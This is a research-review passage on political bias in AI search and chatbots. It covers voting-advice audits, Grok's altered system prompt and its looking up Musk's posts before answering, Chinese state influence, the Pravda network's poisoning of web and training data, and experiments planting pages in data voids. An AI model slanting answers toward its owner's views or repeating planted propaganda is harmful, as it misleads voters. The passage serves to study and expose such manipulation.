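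The researchers also asked ChatGPT for the percentage match with each party. It scored many parties but never Tisza. Its scores also varied between runs, whereas a voting guide would give the same figure each time. For the same Fidesz profile, ChatGPT put the match with the Socialist party MSZP at 25 to 35 per cent in one run and 60 to 70 per cent in another.

Local parties have a similar problem. Before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, the data protection authority tested five chatbots, and fewer than 1 per cent of their recommendations mentioned a specific local party, according to the company blog Beeble, although such parties often win a large share of the vote in Dutch towns. A regional broadcaster also reported that a voting aid had recommended parties that were not standing. In later written answers to the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament, a minister mentioned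 keus.nl, a voting aid built on Anthropic's Claude, and said that the answers of such systems remain unreliable even under very strict instructions.

The economist Marcel Fratzscher asked five chatbots to judge how well possible future governments would perform in Germany and in the state of Saxony-Anhalt. *Die meisten KI geben fundierte und ausgewogene Politikempfehlungen* (Fratzscher, 2026) reports that SuperGrok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, rated the far-right AfD as the most effective future government on nearly half of the economic and social indicators. SuperGrok relied mainly on the AfD's own sources. The other four chatbots gave very different assessments, which Fratzscher considers sound and balanced.

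Nobody can yet check a forecast about a government that might take office in 2029, so the baseline is largely an economist's judgment. The reliance on AfD sources is firmer evidence, because it is a fault no matter which party would govern best. Fratzscher suspects a deliberate distortion. The other four chatbots could draw on the same web, so their different answers point to something specific to SuperGrok, but the answers alone cannot show whether anyone intended it.

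### Which parties and issues get mentioned

Most voters are more likely to ask a short, neutral question, such as who is going to win, than to type 30 opinions into a chatbot. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) tested what such questions bring up. In the days before the European Parliament election of June 2024 and the American presidential election that November, automated browsers searched Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo from five European countries and 15 American counties. They collected 4,358 first pages of results, but from only 18 different queries, repeated from many places and translated where necessary.

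Damião and colleagues also put similar questions to Copilot and ChatGPT and analysed 205 answers, though the paper elsewhere gives the number as 174. For Europe, they counted how often results and answers named parties or politicians from five groups, from the radical left to the radical right. They compared each group's share of these mentions with the parties' seats after the 2019 election, their standing in the polls, and their share of mentions in about 21,500 news items.

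The choice of baseline can decide the result. Say a party has 20 per cent in the polls but gets 40 per cent of all party mentions in the news, because its leader is good at causing rows. Out of 100 party mentions in an AI system's answers, 40 are of this party. Then

bias against the polls = 40 − 20 = +20 points

bias against the news = 40 − 40 = 0

Two auditors who both counted correctly would reach different conclusions, one reporting a serious skew and the other balance, if one used polls as the baseline and the other used news coverage. Comparing a system's answers with polls tests whether it gives parties attention in proportion to their support, while comparing them with news coverage tests only whether it adds to any existing slant in the press.

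ChatGPT's European answers similarly mentioned the radical right more than the polls or past results would justify, but not more than the news did. Google's results exceeded all three baselines. They were 30 points above the polls, 32 above past results and 17 above the news. These figures imply that the radical right's share was about 13 points higher in the news than in the polls, so copying the press could explain less than half of Google's excess over the polls. The other search engines had the same slant, and on Yahoo and DuckDuckGo the radical right got more mentions than all the other groups combined.

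In the United States, which has two main parties, it was more informative to test which issues came up. Damião and colleagues used surveys to sort issues by whether they mattered more to Republican or Democratic voters. Google favoured issues that mattered more to Republicans in 83 per cent of cases. Without the economy, which most voters care about, the figure was 62 per cent. ChatGPT and Copilot named issues that were closer to the whole population's priorities.

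Damião and colleagues conclude that the language models were more balanced than the search engines. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they counted only names in headlines and web addresses for the search engines, but names in the full answer for the models. A headline usually has room for one party, while an answer to "What are the European Parliament parties?" will tend to list them all, so it will look balanced on a count of mentions even if it describes some of them unkindly. The study did not measure tone, so a headline about a radical-right candidate's scandal counted the same as one about his popularity.

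ChatGPT also had no web access in this study, so only Copilot was AI search in the sense used here. In the European test, Copilot was the only system that did not mention the radical right more than any other group. That is mildly encouraging, but it rests on very few answers from a product that has since changed. The paper's supplement dates some of ChatGPT's European answers to June 2025, a year after the vote, which is either an error in the recorded date or a serious flaw in the study.

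ChatGPT mentioned both the Greens and the radical right more than most of the baselines would predict. The Dutch chatbots most often favoured a radical-right party and an alliance that includes the Greens. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the Netherlands was not among the five countries, but a plausible explanation is that language models can place parties with distinctive positions more easily than parties of the centre.

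### When AI Overviews appear on political searches

Google can avoid some of these problems by not showing an AI overview. Among trending American queries, Xu and colleagues got overviews markedly less often for those on politically sensitive topics. Leaving out the overview makes Google less responsible for a political answer, but users still see the ordinary results, which were more skewed than the overviews in the study by Damião and colleagues.

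Shir Weinbrand, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology, was the first to systematically map how Google's AI search summaries treat politics and news. The study covered more than 17,000 search results from April to June 2025, according to ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026). Summaries were fuller for searches about political issues and more restrained for searches about political news.

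Being more careful with news is sensible, because facts change quickly and a model may be out of date. But Google's longest political summaries therefore appear on questions such as immigration or energy policy, where people often disagree about values and framing matters most. Treating issues and news differently does not in itself favour any party, but it would if overviews appeared more readily for the issues on which one party prefers to campaign. The American results for Google's ordinary search suggest this could happen.

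The German advocacy group AlgorithmWatch audited 4,480 election-related searches and found that overviews appeared inconsistently, drew on a narrow set of sources and sometimes favoured one framing over another, according to Renascence's *Google AI Overviews on Elections Found Inconsistent, Narrow* (2026). YouTube featured disproportionately among the sources, as Grossman and colleagues found for searches in general. Inconsistency alone may be random error. To show bias, an auditor would have to search for matched pairs, such as the same question about two rival candidates, and find that overviews regularly appeared for one candidate but not the other.

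### Refusing, redirecting and answering

A system can answer a question about voting, refuse it, or send the user to a better source. The Dutch authority wants systems to refuse. Van der Burgt compares requests for voting advice with requests for help making improvised weapons, which chatbots already refuse.

Refusals have been inconsistent. Damião and colleagues found that Copilot refused 20 per cent of the questions about the European election and none about the American one. ChatGPT refused some European questions on its website but answered all of them through its programming interface, so tests that used only the interface would have missed the refusals. Refusal rates also appeared to vary by country, but the researchers asked only four questions per country, and the totals differ between the paper's tables. By February 2026, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens had reported that the companies'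 measures against voting advice often failed.

In the Hungarian test, ChatGPT and Gemini sometimes declined to say whom the user should vote for, then gave a detailed analysis that pointed to particular parties. An audit that counts refusals by a response's opening sentence will therefore overstate how often systems refuse. Liberties argues that the initial refusal may make the advice more persuasive because it makes the system look careful, but the study didn't test this on users.

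Sending people elsewhere works well for practical questions, where an official source exists. In late 2025 and early 2026, the American group States United asked ChatGPT and Google's AI about registration, polling places, dates and mail voting. Its *AI and Elections* reports that, across nearly 1,000 answers about six states, ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in 39.4 per cent and Google's AI in 55.6 per cent. An answer can give the right date without naming the website. But deadlines differ between states and sometimes change, so a voter given a wrong date and no official link cannot easily notice the mistake.

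There is no official source to recommend for policy questions, and refusing to discuss parties at all would deprive voters of useful information. Jianlong Zhu, a computer scientist at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that people should ask chatbots for information about parties, not for recommendations. Wahl.Chat, which Michel Schimpf and a team of researchers launched before the German election of February 2025, works roughly this way. It answers from party manifestos, attributes each claim to the party that made it, and tells the user when a party has not addressed a point. Schimpf thinks it is less biased than ordinary chatbots, but concedes that a determined user can still get it to give a slanted answer.

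## Documented cases of owners, governments and outsiders steering answers

Some cases offer stronger evidence of deliberate steering than SuperGrok's praise for the AfD. The evidence is an instruction that users could read, a published law, or a propagandist's description of his plan to an audience. These cases show what people can do to an AI search system, but not how often they do it.

### Grok and its owner

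Companies give a chatbot standing instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation. In February 2025, users of X found a new line in the prompt for Grok, xAI's chatbot: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change. He said that an employee had made it without asking anyone for confirmation, and that this employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture (Fortune, 2025). xAI reversed the change after users reported it (The Decoder, 2025).

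This was overriding in Phillips-Brown's sense. If someone asks who spreads misinformation on X, an article that accuses Musk may be among the most relevant pages, and the instruction excluded such articles because of their conclusions. If Babuschkin's account is true, as it may well be, a single employee could change which sources a search product used, and the company's customers found out before its managers acted.

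For several hours one day in May 2025, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, where Musk grew up, in unrelated conversations. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change by an employee, and said it would publish Grok's system prompt on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes long-standing suspicions that Musk or his lieutenants were interfering with Grok for political reasons. It also notes that Grok often contradicted Musk on immigration and transgender issues, so any attempt to make it agree with him had had little success.

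In early July, xAI changed the prompt again, telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported the complaints that followed. These complaints are weak evidence that the answers had changed, especially as Khan and colleagues found that telling models how to treat sources often has little effect. Comparing answers to the same questions from before and after the change would be stronger evidence.

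A few days later, the programmer Simon Willison asked the new Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and demanded a one-word answer. Before replying, Grok searched X for Musk's posts about Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza. Others had already reported this behaviour, and Willison (2025) writes in *Grok* that he reproduced it on his first attempt, though he admits that it was a "gotcha" question.

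In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had made it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. The Decoder (2025) found no official instruction to follow Musk's views. xAI then added a line to the prompt telling Grok not to follow them, and promised to fix the model itself. xAI's explanation is plausible. If it is right, nobody ordered this bias, though the effect on users would have been much the same if somebody had.

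### Advertisements

Owners can also steer answers for money. Google sells advertisements in AI Overviews, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in early 2026, promising that they would not influence the answers. The main danger is that a system will start to favour a company's products in the unlabelled text once the company buys advertisements. A labelled advertisement beside an answer does not make the answer itself biased.

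An auditor could test whether advertising affects an AI's recommendations by requesting them in many product categories before and after some companies begin to advertise, and comparing those companies with others that never advertise. Finding that advertisers are recommended more often would not prove an effect, because large, well-known firms advertise more and models tend to favour famous brands.

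### Chinese rules and Chinese models

Governments can steer answers by law. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but a company that trains one model for every market may carry the restrictions abroad.

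NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested seven leading Chinese chatbots on pro-China false claims (Lin and Blachez, 2026, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*). The chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for ten Western chatbots. Most of the gap came from refusals to discuss topics that Beijing considers sensitive, so the 53 per cent figure is not the rate at which the chatbots spread falsehoods. But a refusal still leaves a user who asks about a false rumour, such as one about Taiwan, without a correction.

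A chatbot's answers can depend on the language used as well as the chatbot's nationality. For another NewsGuard audit, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots, only one of them Chinese, on ten false pro-China claims, asking a neutral question and a leading one about each. The chatbots gave false information in 24 per cent of their English answers and 33 per cent of their Mandarin ones. In English, for example, Mistral's assistant found no credible evidence that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. In Mandarin, it said that they had and cited Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

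DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot in the test, gave false information in 6 of 20 answers in English (30 per cent) and 10 of 20 in Mandarin (50 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. Across all the chatbots tested, the gap was about 20 answers out of 220 in each language. This is firmer evidence, but it rests on only ten claims, and three of the chatbots did worse in English.

The likely cause is that state media dominate what a retriever can find in Mandarin and much of the text that models train on. Lin and Blachez cite a May 2026 study in *Nature* that examined a widely used open collection of training text. Almost a quarter of its material about Chinese leaders and institutions overlapped substantially with state-coordinated phrasing. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the same researchers also found that models described China's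 government more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English, with a similar pattern for other countries with little press freedom. A government that censors its press for domestic reasons can therefore influence foreign models without intending to.

NewsGuard warns that foreign businesses are adopting Chinese models because they are cheap. But its audits tested finished chatbots, which include their makers' filters and search systems. A business that downloads a model and connects it to its own retriever would keep what the model learned in training but not those filters and search systems, so the 53 per cent figure may not apply to it.

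### The Pravda network

Pravda is a network of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez reported for NewsGuard that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time (*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, 2025). The test used 15 false stories (heise online, *Poisoning training data*).

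The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez argued that it writes more for machines than for people, a tactic others call "LLM grooming". They also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, who had told a conference of Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed this. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure ones, and for grouping answers that flagged a claim as disinformation with answers that repeated it. In their own test, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda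 link to support a false claim.

They attribute the citations to data voids, topics on which reliable publishers have written little or nothing, so that a retriever returns whatever exists. The type of question makes a clear difference:

| Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Three on widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Five taken from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 |
| Five matching obscure Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

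Alyukov and colleagues reason that if Pravda had groomed the models successfully, its sites should have turned up for broad questions too. That they didn't is good evidence that Pravda had not changed the models' general view of the world by April 2025. It is weaker evidence against deliberate seeding, because someone who planted pages in data voids would produce the same pattern. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda copies everything and doesn't concentrate on niche subjects. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without aiming at any.

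The two explanations are therefore compatible, because the Pravda network publishes the pages and a data void leads the retriever to pick one. Sadeghi has also accepted, in Lawfare, that some failures are unintended consequences of exposure to widely repeated stories.

The claim that Pravda has entered the models' training is harder to test. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. To see what a model had memorised, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B the openings of articles and let it continue them. It completed a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. But it did not reproduce articles from another Russian operation, although Common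 Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages.

Text in the archive therefore doesn't necessarily end up in a model. The researchers could not run the test on Pravda itself, because most of its articles appeared after Llama's training data ended. Newer models may have learned from them. Some developers now try to prevent this. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose makers removed Pravda and other Russian propaganda sites from its training data. This is also deliberate steering, but the makers disclosed it and explained why, so others can object.

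Blocking the Pravda network's own sites may not keep its claims out of AI search answers. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia articles and user-written notes on X had cited Pravda, so its claims can reach a search system through an otherwise trustworthy page.

### Gaps that anyone can fill

The results of two tests from 2026 seem to conflict on how serious the problem is. In July, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods, and the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. In October, GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70 per cent of its answers and Mistral Large in 71 per cent.

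The choice of claims explains much of the difference. NPR's falsehoods had attracted fact-checks, while GDI, the Global Disinformation Index, chose stories that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets had hardly covered. Repeating a claim is also not the same as endorsing it. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28 per cent and Mistral in 48 per cent. As a share of all answers on such claims, that is

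Claude: 0.70 × 0.28 ≈ 20 per cent

Mistral: 0.71 × 0.48 ≈ 34 per cent

Chance also affects the answers. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Some answers said there was no evidence that it had, while others stated the capture as fact.

NPR also compared chatbots with ordinary search engines and found that the chatbots challenged falsehoods more often, even though it counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links. Google's overviews debunked most of the claims, but Bing's summaries failed on most. Google made the fair objection that such questions are rare, but a propagandist would want people to ask them.

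Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested whether an outsider could deliberately exploit data voids. They planted one page in each of 56 voids and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Material or links from the planted pages appeared in 31 per cent of the answers. Only 26.8 per cent of the answers that used the material carried a warning, and asking in a sceptical tone helped little. Planted material may not persuade anyone who reads it, and an attacker would first have to get people to search for the obscure subject. But the result shows that deliberate manipulation does not require a network of 150 sites.

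### The trade in AI visibility

Many businesses already pay to improve their place in AI answers through generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means adapting web content so that AI systems are more likely to use it. GEO grew out of the practice of improving a site's search ranking. An experiment that Guerra and colleagues cite found that edits to a page ranked fifth could more than double its presence in AI answers. According to Bridgehead Communications (2026), a consultancy that reviewed Google's guidance, Google says GEO is not a separate discipline.

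Some GEO is harmless or even useful, since a page that states its facts clearly also helps human readers. But a researcher at the British think tank Demos, quoted in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026), says the GEO industry also edits content on Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. If a firm posts praise for its own product on a forum, an AI answer may present it as the experience of ordinary buyers.

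Demos worries that states will adopt these methods, though it doesn't accuse GEO companies of working for them. Its researchers tested five models on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian front that poses as a human rights group and is under EU and American sanctions. In 16.6 per cent of answers, the models endorsed the group's material, repeated it uncritically or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. Models unintentionally favour official-sounding sources, which may have helped the group. Several of the models were small or old, and OpenAI said it had since retired its model used in the test.

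Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, looked at which publishers could sway political answers. In May 2026, they collected 3,861 answers about American and Japanese parties from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They sorted the cited sources by how hard it is to publish there. Anyone can post on a social platform or set up a website, but newspapers have editors, and university and government sites are harder still to publish on.

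Sources where anyone can publish supplied 12.9 per cent of Gemini's American citations and 17.2 per cent of its Japanese ones, but almost none of GPT-5's. The website of the party in question supplied 67.2 per cent of GPT-5's American citations and 83.1 per cent of its Japanese ones. This makes GPT-5 harder for outsiders to manipulate, but voters who ask about a party mostly get the party's account of itself.

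Mochizuki and Noguchi also conclude that ruling parties are more exposed than opposition parties. For questions about the Republicans, GPT-5 drew 10.3 per cent of its citations from the party's own site, compared with 86.8 per cent for the four American opposition parties. Three of those four are tiny, so the gap may partly reflect size rather than power, possibly because other pages about a big party crowd out its own site. But the Green Party's name returned more Google hits than either major party's, and the models still cited its own site often, though some of those hits may concern Green parties in other countries. The study measured only exposure, since Mochizuki and Noguchi didn't plant any material.

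### What outsiders can detect

Deliberate and accidental slants can look identical in an answer, but the people behind a deliberate slant can counter attempts to fix it. An accidental slant in training data doesn't change while engineers correct it, whereas a propagandist can register new sites after a company blocks the old ones, and an owner who wants a slant can put it back.

Outsiders discovered the Grok episodes by reading the February instruction in the prompt, noticing how out of place the May replies were, and seeing the searches for Musk's posts on the screen. Reading the prompt would not have revealed those searches, because it contained no instruction to run them. A hidden instruction to give Musk's critics slightly less weight would have been much harder to find. It would have shifted the citations a little, and an auditor might have attributed the shift to chance, since Grossman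 and colleagues found that Gemini's sources change a good deal when someone repeats a query.

Refusals by Chinese chatbots are easy to detect, and the law behind them is public, but an outsider can't tell how much of a model's behaviour comes from the law and how much from its training text. In the Pravda case, researchers can count the sites, the archived pages and the citations, but only the developers know which pages they trained on. Paid influence on the unlabelled part of an answer may be the hardest to prove, because the contracts are private and the recommended product may be the best one. The known cases were mostly crude or done openly, so they are a poor guide to how much subtle steering there is.

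## What experiments and surveys show about effects on users

Psychologists began testing how slanted search results affect people well before AI search existed. In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five randomised experiments with 4,556 participants in the United States and India, using search results that favoured one candidate. According to *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the same series, the slanted results shifted the voting preferences of 20 to 80 per cent of undecided voters, though the top of that range applies only to some demographic groups.

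*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* describes an experiment with more than 2,000 Americans in which only 8.6 per cent noticed that the search results were biased. On average, the opinions of those who noticed shifted even further than those of the other participants. This may be because they read more of the slanted results, and not because awareness of bias makes people gullible.

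In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, a follow-up experiment, slanted search results worked mainly by lowering people's ratings of the other candidate. Among people who saw only slanted rankings, the favoured candidate's average rating barely changed (7.10 before the search and 6.90 after), while the rival's fell from 7.07 to 4.42. Adding a box with a slanted answer above the results raised the shift in votes from 44.1 to 48.7 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people who saw the box opened fewer results, 3.35 on average compared with 4.25 for those who didn't.

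Two things limit how much slanted search rankings change opinions. *From SERPs to Sound* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that people with strong views seldom change them after a search. And in an experiment reported in *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024), a ranking's slant predicted changes of opinion only when participants clicked through to articles. AI search largely removes the need to click, because the text is already on the page.

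### Narrower questions

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, tested whether conversational search changes what people ask. (A different Sharma led the study of sycophancy.) They gave 115 people a controversial topic, such as whether the American government should provide universal health care. Each person used an ordinary search engine, a conversational one, or a conversational one with links to its sources. All three systems searched the same 47 documents on the topic, 18 in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral.

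People using conversational search asked more one-sided questions than people using an ordinary search engine. The documents were balanced, so a slanted collection cannot explain the difference. In a second experiment, with 213 people, the researchers gave the generator an opinion, and the questions became even more one-sided when that opinion matched the user's. Part of the effect may come from query length, since the ordinary search engine matched words, which encourages short queries with little room for an opinion.

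*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) found a similar narrowing in a randomised experiment on searches for live events. People who used a chat interface searched fewer of the three categories (music, sports, and arts and theatre) and more often asked for things that the site didn't list. A likely cause is that the chat showed people a small part of the catalogue, close to what they already had in mind. Personalisation was not the cause, because the site kept no user profiles. The finding may not apply to political questions, since researching them is very different from looking for a concert.

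### Slanted answers that look neutral

An answer can influence people without arguing for a position. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) calls this covert political bias and gives examples such as adding caveats to only one side's claims. Users find it hard to spot in a single response because it shows up only when they compare how a model treats both sides.

The experiment closest to an AI Overview is by Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. (This is a different team from the Xu and colleagues who measured how often overviews appear.) They showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic had the same mix of results, with four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. Most participants also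 saw a 100-word AI summary that mentioned only the benefits or only the harms. The summary emphasized one side without adding information, because it drew entirely on the results below it.

The table shows how much each summary changed people's views on a six-point scale, compared with people who saw no summary. A plus sign means a more favourable view of the product or practice.

| Outcome | Benefits-only summary | Harms-only summary |
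|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | +0.38 | −0.40 |
| Intention to use it | +0.15 (could be chance) | −0.35 |
| Views on policy | +0.06 (could be chance) | −0.34 |

Attitudes changed by about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's answers spread. That is modest for one person but could matter across millions of searches. Benefits-only summaries had more effect on people who knew little about the topic, and people who trusted AI more were generally easier to persuade. A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle.

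Participants could not click on the search results, which had invented web addresses, and they typically spent under five minutes on the whole study. The experiment also had no balanced summary for comparison. It shows how a one-sided overview can affect users even when balanced results appear directly below it, but it did not measure how often Google produces one-sided overviews.

Talking with a slanted model can also change people's opinions. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Republicans and Democrats discussed obscure political topics with GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made the model liberal, conservative or neutral. The model did not search the web, but participants treated it much like a search engine, and in about 81 per cent of their first questions they asked what the topic was.

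On topics that conservatives usually support, the conservative model made Democrats more supportive than the neutral model did. The odds of a larger shift in the conservative direction were about 2.7 times as high (coefficient 0.98, e^0.98 ≈ 2.7). On liberal topics, the conservative model's effect was larger for both parties, with odds about four times as high. Part of this gap arose because the neutral model moved both parties in a liberal direction, so a model may influence people even without an instruction to take sides.

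Participants also divided a city budget, asked the model for feedback and then revised their figures. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. These are large changes, but the budget was imaginary, and people may revise one more easily than they change a real opinion. Recognising the model's bias did not reduce its effect. People who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected, but Fisher and colleagues didn't assign that knowledge at random, so something else about those people may explain the difference.

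### Open persuasion and warnings

In experiments on open persuasion, researchers tell a model to change someone's mind. These experiments are a poor guide to ordinary search answers, but they provide the best evidence on whether warnings help. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on some question, such as whether tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which was instructed to persuade them of the economists' view while staying truthful.

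Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Other participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a picture of its chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced persuasion by

(1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 ≈ 28 per cent

The true reduction may be somewhat larger. DiGiuseppe and Robison chose people who had just expressed a misconception, and some would probably have given a milder answer the second time even without a conversation. If that accounted for 0.2 points of each fall, the model's effect would be 1.00 point without the warning and 0.66 with it, a reduction of 34 per cent.

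This seems to conflict with the finding that people who notice bias are no less affected by it. Timing may explain the difference, since these participants read the warning before the conversation. They also read that the model was against their own party, and they responded by writing and arguing more. A general warning that AI companies try to correct for bias in their models had less effect than one about bias towards the other party.

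But the warning made people resist claims that most economists accept. It didn't help them tell slanted claims from accurate ones, and it reduced their general trust in chatbots. Labeling every AI answer as possibly biased could therefore protect some users from slanted answers but stop others from learning something true.

Researchers know much less about how long these effects last. Xu, Fisher, DiGiuseppe and their colleagues all questioned people soon after they had seen the AI's text. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that people temporarily gave more priority to personal concerns after discussing dilemmas with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed not to advocate values or recommend actions. Repetition may matter more than duration for a product that people use every day. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, another paper in Epstein's series, reports that repeated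 exposure to similarly biased content produces larger shifts. No experiment described here followed the same people through months of ordinary AI searches.

### What people click and check

Users could catch some slanted answers by opening the cited pages, but very few do. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for the Pew Research Center. People clicked a source cited in an AI Overview on about 1 per cent of pages with an overview. They clicked an ordinary result on 8 per cent of pages with an overview and 15 per cent of pages without. They also ended their browsing session more often after a page with an overview (26 per cent) than after a page without one (16 per cent).

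These figures can't show that the overviews caused the difference, because Google tends to show overviews for questions that a short answer can settle. The gap remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and form of the query. They collected the results pages in April, so some panellists may have seen different pages when they searched in March. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) reports that Google disputed Pew's method.

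In an experiment reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) paid 1,065 Americans to install a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For one group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A second group saw Google as usual, and a third went to AI Mode for every search. Over 95 per cent of people in the first two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure.

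Google chose to show an overview on about four searches in ten. On those searches, according to figures from a revised version that Radsch reports, people made 0.37 clicks to outside websites when they saw the overview and 0.62 when the extension had hidden it. The reduction is

(0.62 − 0.37) / 0.62 ≈ 40 per cent

Users clicked on no outside site in 73 per cent of these searches with the overview and 54 per cent without it. The two groups behaved alike on searches where Google had no overview to show, which is strong evidence that the overviews caused the difference. The effect appeared only when the overview was at the top of the page. Across all searches, including those without an overview, the April draft gives 0.52 clicks per search with overviews and 0.64 without, a fall of about 19 per cent.

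Publishers base their legal complaints on lost visits. For bias, it matters more that people with overviews consulted fewer sources and didn't make up for it elsewhere, running no more searches than the group without overviews. In an article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen add that only about 8 per cent of clicks came from citations inside the overviews. Visitors who reached a website stayed no longer than those in the other group, which is evidence against Google's claim that AI sends publishers fewer but better visits.

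People who saw overviews rated Google's quality and the ease of finding information no higher than people who didn't. Radsch's headline that overviews "Give Users Nothing" goes too far, because the survey measured what people thought of Google, not whether they had found correct answers or saved time. People can get a better or worse answer without knowing it. The participants were also desktop users recruited through a paid survey site, and the experiment did not measure their opinions on political topics.

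People in the AI Mode group made 0.36 clicks per search and rated their experience about 3 out of 5, compared with about 4 in the other groups. Many left the study or installed software to get the ordinary results back. Those who stayed probably liked AI Mode more than those who left, so the average user's opinion may have been lower than the ratings suggest. But people who choose AI Mode could feel differently from people who have to use it for everything.

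People sometimes leave a search page without clicking because it has already answered their question, which search engineers call "good abandonment". *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a test of a ranking model in which clicks improved while predicted good abandonment declined, so counting clicks alone would have been misleading. Not clicking is harmless when someone wants the boiling point of ethanol, but a person who wants to know whether immigration lowers wages will have seen one summary of the argument and none of its sources.

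### Trust, news and voting

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed a representative sample of 4,927 Americans identical information, presented as results from either AI search or ordinary search. The questions included whether gun control affects crime and how often adults need vaccines. On average, people trusted the information less when they thought AI had produced it. Republicans, people with degrees and frequent users of AI trusted the AI results more than others did.

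Adding links increased trust, and invalid or invented links increased it as much as real ones. The increase was larger for people with less education. Pew's panellists opened a cited source in 1 per cent of visits. Together, these findings suggest that citations often reassure people who never check them. Li and Aral also highlighted text in colours that showed the model's confidence. People trusted the answers less even when the colours signalled high confidence, so a company that discloses uncertainty may lose users' trust to competitors that don't.

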